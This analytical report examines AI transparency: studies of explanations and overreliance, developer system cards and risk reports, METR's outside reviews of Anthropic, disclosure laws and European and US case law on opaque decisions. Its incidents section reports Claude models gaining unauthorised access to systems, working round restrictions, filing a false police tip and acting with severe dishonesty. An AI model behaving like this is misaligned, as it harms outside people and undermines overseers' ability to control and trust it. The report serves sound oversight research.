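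*When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), a later study by de Fine Licht and colleagues, found that openness made people who read about decisions in schools more willing to accept the procedure. A careful justification after a decision behind closed doors usually worked as well as an open meeting, which did better only when the discussion came close to a democratic ideal. Governments may find this encouraging, since giving reasons is easier than opening meetings. It also means that a well-written justification can win acceptance from people who cannot check whether it describes how officials really decided.

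### Accepting wrong advice

Studies of whether explanations help people judge a system need to include cases in which the system is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) included such cases. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's advice and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

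The AI's advice made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

It was important that the AI was no better than the participants. Earlier experiments had often used a more accurate AI, so anything that made people more likely to follow the AI's advice would improve their results. For example, a hypothetical loan officer uses a tool to help her approve or refuse 100 applications. Without explanations, she follows 70% of its correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. With explanations, she follows 90% of the correct advice and 70% of the wrong advice.

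| | Her correct decisions without explanations | Her correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that is right 80 times in 100 | 56 + 12 = 68 | 72 + 6 = 78 |
| Tool that is right 50 times in 100 | 35 + 30 = 65 | 45 + 15 = 60 |

(In each sum, the first number counts correct advice she followed and the second counts wrong advice she rejected.) With explanations, she has become worse at telling good advice from bad, because the gap between how often she follows each has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 20. The explanations still appear to be a great success with the better tool, but with the worse tool the same change in behaviour leads her to make five fewer correct decisions. Researchers who tested only the better tool would have missed this and recommended the explanations.

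Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They had 308 people answer questions with the help of a model's responses, and explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect responses alike. Language models can easily produce fluent reasons for false answers, so explanations alone can't be relied on to protect users.

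People can miss a model's mistakes even when the model is simple enough to follow. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Across experiments with 3,800 participants, those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. A tenant who sees the formula behind her score might likewise be too busy following the calculation to notice that it leaves out her housing voucher.

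Two meta-analyses, which combine results from many experiments, look at people's performance instead of their trust. One of them, Schemmer and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), found that people did better with an AI that explained itself than with no AI. However, it found no effect from adding explanations to the AI's advice, so the benefit came from the advice itself.

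*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Explanations made no significant difference to this. Yet when Quinnipiac University asked people to imagine proof that an AI tool read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81% wanted both the tool and a human, and only 3% would rely on the tool alone. A doctor can catch some of the tool's errors, but she can also overrule it when it is right.

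Much of this research used online volunteers on short tasks, with little at stake. A radiologist who has used the same tool for two years has had time to learn where it fails, and may be more suspicious of its explanations or may have stopped reading them.

### Trust that falls when the system is bad

A disclosure meets the standard of calibrated trust when people rely less on a bad system or a wrong output, and no less on a good one. Schilke and Reimann's experiments and the pooled correlation cannot show whether this happened, because neither separates good uses of AI from bad ones.

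People's trust responds more sensibly to information about performance. Yin and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), told participants how accurate a model was and then let them see how it performed. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected trust, and the observed accuracy could change how much the stated figure mattered. This is roughly how people should treat a company's claims, but they can only do so if they see outcomes. A landlord, for example, rarely learns how the applicants he rejected would have done as tenants.

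Zhang and colleagues, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), found that showing a model's confidence in each prediction helped people calibrate their trust, while explaining the prediction had no noticeable effect on calibration. Better calibration did not make the decisions people made with the model's help more accurate. If people are unsure about the same cases as the model, knowing when to doubt it does not tell them the right answer.

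Disclosure seems to help people most when it makes an AI's answers easier to check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on incorrect responses when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when using the explanation to check the answer took much less effort than solving the maze. A highlighted path through a maze is easy to check, but a credit applicant can't easily check a list of the factors behind a score unless they know what the factors should have been.

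Designers can also make people think before they see an AI's advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues compared such designs with ordinary explanations in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 participants. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A company that chose designs by user ratings would probably have rejected the most effective ones.

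## What AI developers disclose about capabilities and limits, and who checks

People can better judge how much to trust an AI system when they know how well it performs. For the most capable models, most of that information comes from the companies that sell them, mainly in *system cards*, which are published reports on a model's tested capabilities, limits and risks.

### Inside a system card

System cards grew out of the *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document on a model's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. Today's cards are far longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its language models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers safety tests before release and the models' responses to requests that break Anthropic's rules. It also covers "reward hacking", in which a model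 scores well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded, and an alignment assessment, a search for signs that the models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

A card from 2026 shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, and *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on its card, collects the failure rates for reckless and destructive actions. In one test the model failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a deliberately harsher test, testers supplied the start of the model's work and let it continue, and it behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone could accurately quote either 0.8% or 25% from the card as the model's failure rate, but neither is the rate a customer should expect.

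Anthropic's monitoring of the model comes closer to that rate. Anthropic found that the model got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. In a billion responses, those limits would allow up to 100,000 evasions and 2,000 clear deceptions. The figures include only what the monitoring caught. Anthropic also warned the first users against leaving the model unmonitored.

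Developers often tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while reassuring governments about risk. Investors can take an announcement that a model is dangerously good at hacking as a sign that the model is capable. Such an announcement harms the company less than admitting a fault would, so it is weaker evidence of candour.

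### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere have scored how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets one point for each item it discloses about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it after release.

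*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third and latest edition, gives 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens once a model is in use.

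The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition has new indicators, on subjects such as data acquisition and monitoring, and includes companies that the researchers had not scored before. Participation also affects the scores. In 2024, the developers' own submissions disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public. In 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), only seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers had to prepare the other six, including Anthropic's. Still, some of the drops are large. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, and the new indicators are unlikely to explain all of that.

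In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine on how they built their models. Business customers may worry about being sued over a supplier's training data, and they can take their money elsewhere, which ordinary chatbot users seldom threaten to do. This roughly fits the unravelling argument, since a company has a reason to disclose to customers it might lose.

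Developers earn a point for publishing a test result, whether it is good or bad, and the researchers do not rerun the test. A high score is therefore not evidence of a good model. The scores also cover models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer ones have since replaced.

### Disclosure laws for the largest models

Stanford HAI concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company chooses to care about it. The European Union, California and New York have each tried to leave companies less choice.

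The EU's AI Act places duties on every *provider* (developer) of a general-purpose model. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, and keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can demand. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Those that sign a voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office a detailed safety report on each such model, and publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

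California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a report summarising their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

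New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator.

| | Published | Given only to regulators | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Technical documentation on request; for systemic-risk models, serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
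| California SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties differ greatly. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion €600 million. A single $1 million fine would not deter the company in the earlier example, which gained $10 million in extra sales from a false report, even if it were certain to be caught. New York's legislature originally passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down. California's protection for employees who report dangers may be a stronger deterrent than its fines, since an engineer is more likely than an inspector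 to recognise a false statement about her own model.

The state laws may not last in their current form. Anthropic has shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

California asks developers to report how they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. At federal level, checks on developers depend on an agreement that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

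In December the White House announced that the six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that control standards and board reviews are due in January, after the auditors are to be hired. The companies will also be hiring their own auditors, the same arrangement that gave bond-rating agencies a reason to give generous ratings. An audit of internal controls mainly establishes whether a company follows its procedures, so a company with poor procedures could pass and still have a dangerous model.

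### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed public record of an outside check on a leading developer concerns Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic assessed whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the 186-page report covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

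Anthropic argued that its models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knew about was unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely to exist. It added that if a model did misbehave, safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the damage. The company also published a review of this argument by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review was not independent.

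In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with some embarrassing disclosures it did not have to make. They include an instance of unmonitored agents having unrestricted access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. He also notes that cyberattacks are missing from the three main dangers.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

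METR agrees with the developer that the risk is low, but attributes this to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the developer's safeguards. This disagreement matters more than the shared conclusion because, if METR is right, the risk will not stay low as models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

Showing that a model's capabilities are limited is also getting harder. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not set an upper bound on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on other evidence, including information from Anthropic.

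Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of everything published would therefore have trusted the monitoring more than the reviewers did.

METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, Anthropic's February 2026 case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but evidence that appeared later persuaded it.

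In November METR published two further assessments, based on much deeper access to the company than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The public can read METR's conclusions and a description of what was redacted, but has to trust METR's account of the evidence it cannot see.

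How far readers can trust an outside review depends partly on the reviewer's terms of access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's October review. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. A veto is most harmful when used in secret, because readers cannot tell a suppressed review from one that never took place. Anthropic has since changed the terms. In mid-October it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, with no veto over publishing their risk analysis, according to the Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

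*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same building as some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

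METR's conduct partly answers the charge about independence, because a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call its host's evidence far from adequate. The reviews do not answer the charge about power. METR can tell the public that Anthropic's safeguards are weak, but it cannot make Anthropic strengthen them. Still, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about them.

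### Incidents that came to light late

Risk reports are forecasts, and incidents are one way to check them. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its models had acted on real systems they were not supposed to touch.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on 30 July. In August, while assembling files for METR, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth case, from January.

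The fourth case had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months, and preparing for an outside evaluator helped uncover it. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else of similar or worse severity. This search was much more thorough than the first, but it relied on one of the company's own models to recognise misconduct by others.

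On 9 October Anthropic published more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police had marked the tip as spam but, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

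Both assessments can be right. A tip that ended up in a spam folder did little damage, and the police had good reason to want to know at once that a machine had written it. Incident-reporting laws would not have helped the police. California's definition of a critical safety incident is mostly limited to death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the EU's to serious harm, so a discarded false tip falls far below both thresholds. Anthropic decided for itself whether the case was worth reporting and how long to investigate it.

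On 4 August an outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, disclosed a more serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary customers' use. Anthropic published its own analysis eleven weeks after the institute's report and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

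The company's first explanations were not always so frank. Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed such incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

A company's admission of fault is more believable than a report of no problems, because companies rarely invent their own failures. But the number of admissions is a poor way to compare developers. Anthropic found most of these cases by searching its records. A developer that never searched would have nothing to report, so ranking companies by fewest published incidents might put the least careful one first.

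### Findings too dangerous to publish

Publishing some information could do more harm than keeping it private. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They describe the weaknesses as mathematical and not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

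In July Anthropic had published similar work in detail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals nothing to exploit. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, and publishing the method would let attackers start work before banks and governments had replaced that cryptography.

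Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the claim. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on the July work, explains that a complete attack can be easy to check when it is public, because anyone can run the code on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Subtler speed-ups are harder to check, even with a computer-verified proof, because an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what its authors think it means.

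A developer can sometimes prove an ability without revealing the method. If an outsider creates a key and the company forges a signature for it, the forgery is convincing evidence. But this would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it works only if the attack is already practical. Alternatively, the company can let a few trusted experts examine the discovery. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US government, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The agency sells no AI models, so its confirmation is more credible than the companies' own claims, although it too got its information through official channels.

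Ordinary users received one useful piece of advice, to move to newer "post-quantum" standards that do not share the weaknesses, but no clear idea of how urgent the move was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that three US agencies jointly saw no immediate and widespread threat, while one of them, the National Security Agency, described "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. The article also objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

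That objection is strongest against secrecy with no end date. Security researchers commonly give a software maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before publishing it. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer, but the companies could have committed to publishing once the main systems had switched to new cryptography, and their statement contains no such commitment.

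The case for secrecy is also weaker for the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment. Details that would speed up rival developers might increase the danger to everyone, as Anthropic implies, but they are also trade secrets that a company would want to hide even if they were harmless. METR could at least describe which kinds of evidence were missing and how much its conclusions depended on them.

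## Why human rights depend on knowing how a decision was made

System cards and risk reports describe a model in general, but a woman who has been refused a visa needs information about that one decision. Human rights law entitles her to some of it. Europe's general human rights treaties don't mention AI or explainability, so lawyers derive a duty of transparency from older rights by showing that people can't use those rights without knowing how a decision was made.

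### Five rights and the information they need

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law. Together, they protect five rights that depend on information.

| Right | European Convention | EU Charter |
|---|---|---|
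| Effective remedy | Article 13 | Article 47 |
| Fair hearing | Article 6 | Article 47 |
| Non-discrimination | Article 14 | Article 21 |
| Privacy and data protection | Article 8 | Articles 7 and 8 |
| Reasons for administrative decisions | No separate article | Article 41 |

Suppose the consulate refused the visa because a risk-scoring program had confused the applicant with a namesake who once overstayed.

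Her right to an *effective remedy* fails first, because she has to decide whether to appeal and on what ground. If the letter says only that she poses a risk, she cannot know that she was mistaken for someone else, which would be easy to prove, and she may give up. The EU Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the 2020 case *R.N.N.S.* The Dutch authorities had refused visas because another country objected, without telling the applicants what the objection was. The Court held that applicants must be able to learn the reasons, so that they can decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. In Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023), the legal scholar Evelien Brouwer compares visa refusals of this kind to black-box decisions by algorithm.

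If the applicant appeals, her right to a *fair hearing* includes seeing the evidence the other side gives the judge and replying to it. She can answer a claim that she overstayed in 2019 by producing her passport, but she can't challenge a program's rating of 87 out of 100 without knowing what it was based on.

The right to *non-discrimination* also covers what European law treats as indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral criterion, such as a postcode, puts one group at a disadvantage. Proving it requires the results of many applicants, as in Mary Louis's case, and only the consulate has those results.

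Courts have found ways round this problem that do not involve explaining a decision. Two rulings make the organisation that uses a system bear the consequences when its workings are secret. In Danfoss (1989), the EU Court of Justice considered a Danish employer whose pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less. It held that once women show that their average pay is lower across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, who had used facial recognition without properly checking it for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of the software secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the police from their duty to check.

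The rights to *privacy and data protection* allow governments to use personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The Charter lets people see the data an organisation holds about them and have errors corrected. The visa applicant cannot correct the overstay on her record unless she knows it is there. A court cannot judge whether the intrusion is proportionate without knowing what data the program uses and how often its results are right.

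Article 41 of the Charter obliges the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. The Court of Justice treats this duty as a general principle that also binds national authorities when they apply EU law. An authority can breach the duty when it makes a decision, whether or not anybody appeals. An official who does not know why a program flagged an applicant can report the flag but cannot give a reason for the decision.

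All these rights primarily bind public authorities. A tenant in Louis's position in Europe could not invoke Article 41 against a private screening company and would depend on anti-discrimination and data protection legislation. Ljungholm (2026) argues that such EU legislation falls short of the Charter because the people most at risk find its protections hard to invoke and even harder to enforce.

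### Ligue des droits humains

An EU directive requires airlines to hand over booking data on their passengers. A unit in each country compares the data with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out travellers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the scheme. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU upheld the directive but narrowed what the units may do.

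The Court excluded machine-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human review. It relied mainly on the wording of the directive, since criteria that a system can change are not "pre-determined". It also raised a concern about rights, because the opacity of AI technology might make it impossible to understand why a program had matched a particular passenger. Officials could not then properly review the match, and the passenger might lose her right under Article 47 to challenge it in court, particularly as discriminatory.

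Before any court case, the authorities need not reveal the criteria to a passenger, but they must make sure she understands how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to do the same unless State security is at stake.

Brouwer asks how a passenger can judge her chances at the earlier stage without knowing the criteria. If the authorities tell her that the program considers routes, payment methods and booking times, she understands roughly how it works but still does not know that paying in cash counted against her.

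Lawyers disagree about how much machine learning the Court ruled out. Rotenberg (2022) describes the judgment as a red line for machine-learning techniques, while another essay in Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the scope of the prohibition debatable. The judgment's wording favours a narrower reading than Rotenberg's. If engineers train a neural network once, freeze it and have officials approve it, the network does not change its own criteria, so the argument based on the word "pre-determined" would not exclude it. But the network could be just as opaque as a system that keeps learning, and the argument from Article 47 would still apply in full.

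### SyRI

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, linked data on taxes, benefits, housing, debts and many other subjects to find people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. If the system flagged someone, an agency could open an investigation. The government used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. The government kept the risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt to it, and the law did not require it to tell people that it had processed their data.

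In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled in favour of several civil society groups. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because it did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into private life. Secrecy was central to this finding. The claimants said SyRI used deep learning and the government denied it, but the court could not check who was right because the government had not disclosed the model. The court also could not tell whether the system discriminated against poor people or migrants.

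The problem was that the government kept the model secret, whatever its type. Even a short formula would have raised the same objection if the government had not disclosed it.

The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 because the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes how those authorities used a black-box model that was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) states that the SyRI ruling ultimately led to the resignation, but that ruling concerned a separate affair.

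The childcare affair is often cited as a case for explainability, and many of the parents could not find out why officials suspected them. But officials also demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, and the highest administrative court upheld that practice until 2019. An accurate explanation of the risk score would not have protected parents from that rule.

### Houston and Loomis

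American courts usually approach these questions through *due process*, the constitutional rule that government may not take away a person's liberty or property without a fair procedure.

Houston's school district rated teachers with scores from a private company, SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores, and the district did not check them. The district accepted that errors could occur, but would not promptly correct one, because changing one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

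In May 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. They lost their other claims, including one that the scoring was too irrational to be constitutional. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify. In the court's view, SAS could keep its software secret, but an agency had to stop using a secret algorithm for such decisions if it made a fair procedure impossible.

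In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court reached nearly the opposite result. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, that put him at high risk of reoffending. He received six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company would not reveal how it weighed the factors.

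The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records used to calculate the scores, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed it without the scores. For future cases, the court held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing scores to warn judges that the weighting is secret and that some studies suggest the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

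Checking the inputs to a risk score catches only some errors. A defendant can confirm that the file correctly lists three previous arrests, but not whether the program treats them as a minor factor or the decisive one. Similarly, a judge who is warned that a score may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants does not learn by how much, so she cannot tell whether to adjust the score slightly or ignore it.

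The two outcomes differ largely because of what else supported each decision. The Houston scores could end a teacher's career almost by themselves, whereas the Wisconsin court believed the COMPAS scores had made no difference. That belief is hard to test, because a judge who has seen a high score cannot be certain what she would have done without it.

### Enough information to contest, or an explainable model

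None of these rulings establishes a general right to an explainable model. In The Hague, Houston and Wisconsin, people could not examine the system because a government or company had chosen to keep it secret. Requiring simpler models would not have helped them, since an owner can keep a simple model secret too. Only *Ligue des droits humains* considered systems that might be impossible to understand even with full access. The Court of Justice's 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling on credit scoring also concerns what people must be told, not which models companies may use.

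France's Constitutional Council has come closest to requiring explainable models. In 2018 it held that an authority that decides individual cases by algorithm alone must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in her case. It concluded that an authority may not base such decisions solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

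The French decision and the reasoning in *Ligue des droits humains* point to a conditional rule. Under this rule, a person has a right to enough information to contest a decision, and an authority may not base the decision on a system that cannot supply that information. This amounts to a ban on opaque models for some uses, but for others an authority can comply by different means. Houston could have had an independent body recalculate the scores. A consulate could use an opaque program to choose which applications to examine closely, and then have an official decide each one on grounds she can state.

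That last arrangement protects people only if the official makes the decision. Ljungholm warns that human reviewers may rubber-stamp the algorithm's decisions. The Court of Justice requires staff to review every passenger match individually. This review matters because at least five in six of the people the automated screening flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. A reviewer who approved every match would have wrongly sent all of them on to the police.

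### When only a court or an expert sees the system

Governments and companies often propose to show a system only to a judge or an independent expert. There is a good case for this, because publishing the criteria for screening passengers would help smugglers avoid them, and few passengers could understand source code. An expert can also test for discrimination across thousands of results. *Ligue des droits humains* provides for such access outside the courtroom too. Even if nobody sues, each unit's data protection officer must be able to see the criteria and databases, and the national supervisory authority may examine them.

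But a court can correct only the errors that people bring to it. Suppose a program wrongly flags 1,000 people, and a court with full access corrects every error that reaches it. The court corrects 20 errors if the refusal letters give no reasons and 2% of these people appeal, but 200 if the letters give reasons and 20% appeal.

The person affected may also know something that no expert can find in the software. In the visa example, an expert would see that the program worked as intended when it marked down an applicant with an overstay on her record, but only the applicant knows that the overstay was not hers.

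The Court of Justice addressed this problem in ZZ, a 2013 case about an EU citizen whom the United Kingdom had excluded on security grounds. It held that a court must independently examine whether secrecy is justified, and that the government must prove that full disclosure would endanger State security. Even then, the government must tell the person the essence of the grounds against him. Under this rule, the consulate in the visa example could keep its program secret but would have to mention the overstay.

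Access also does little to help a court that cannot use it. In *Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem, yet the court had turned down the manufacturer's request to submit a brief.

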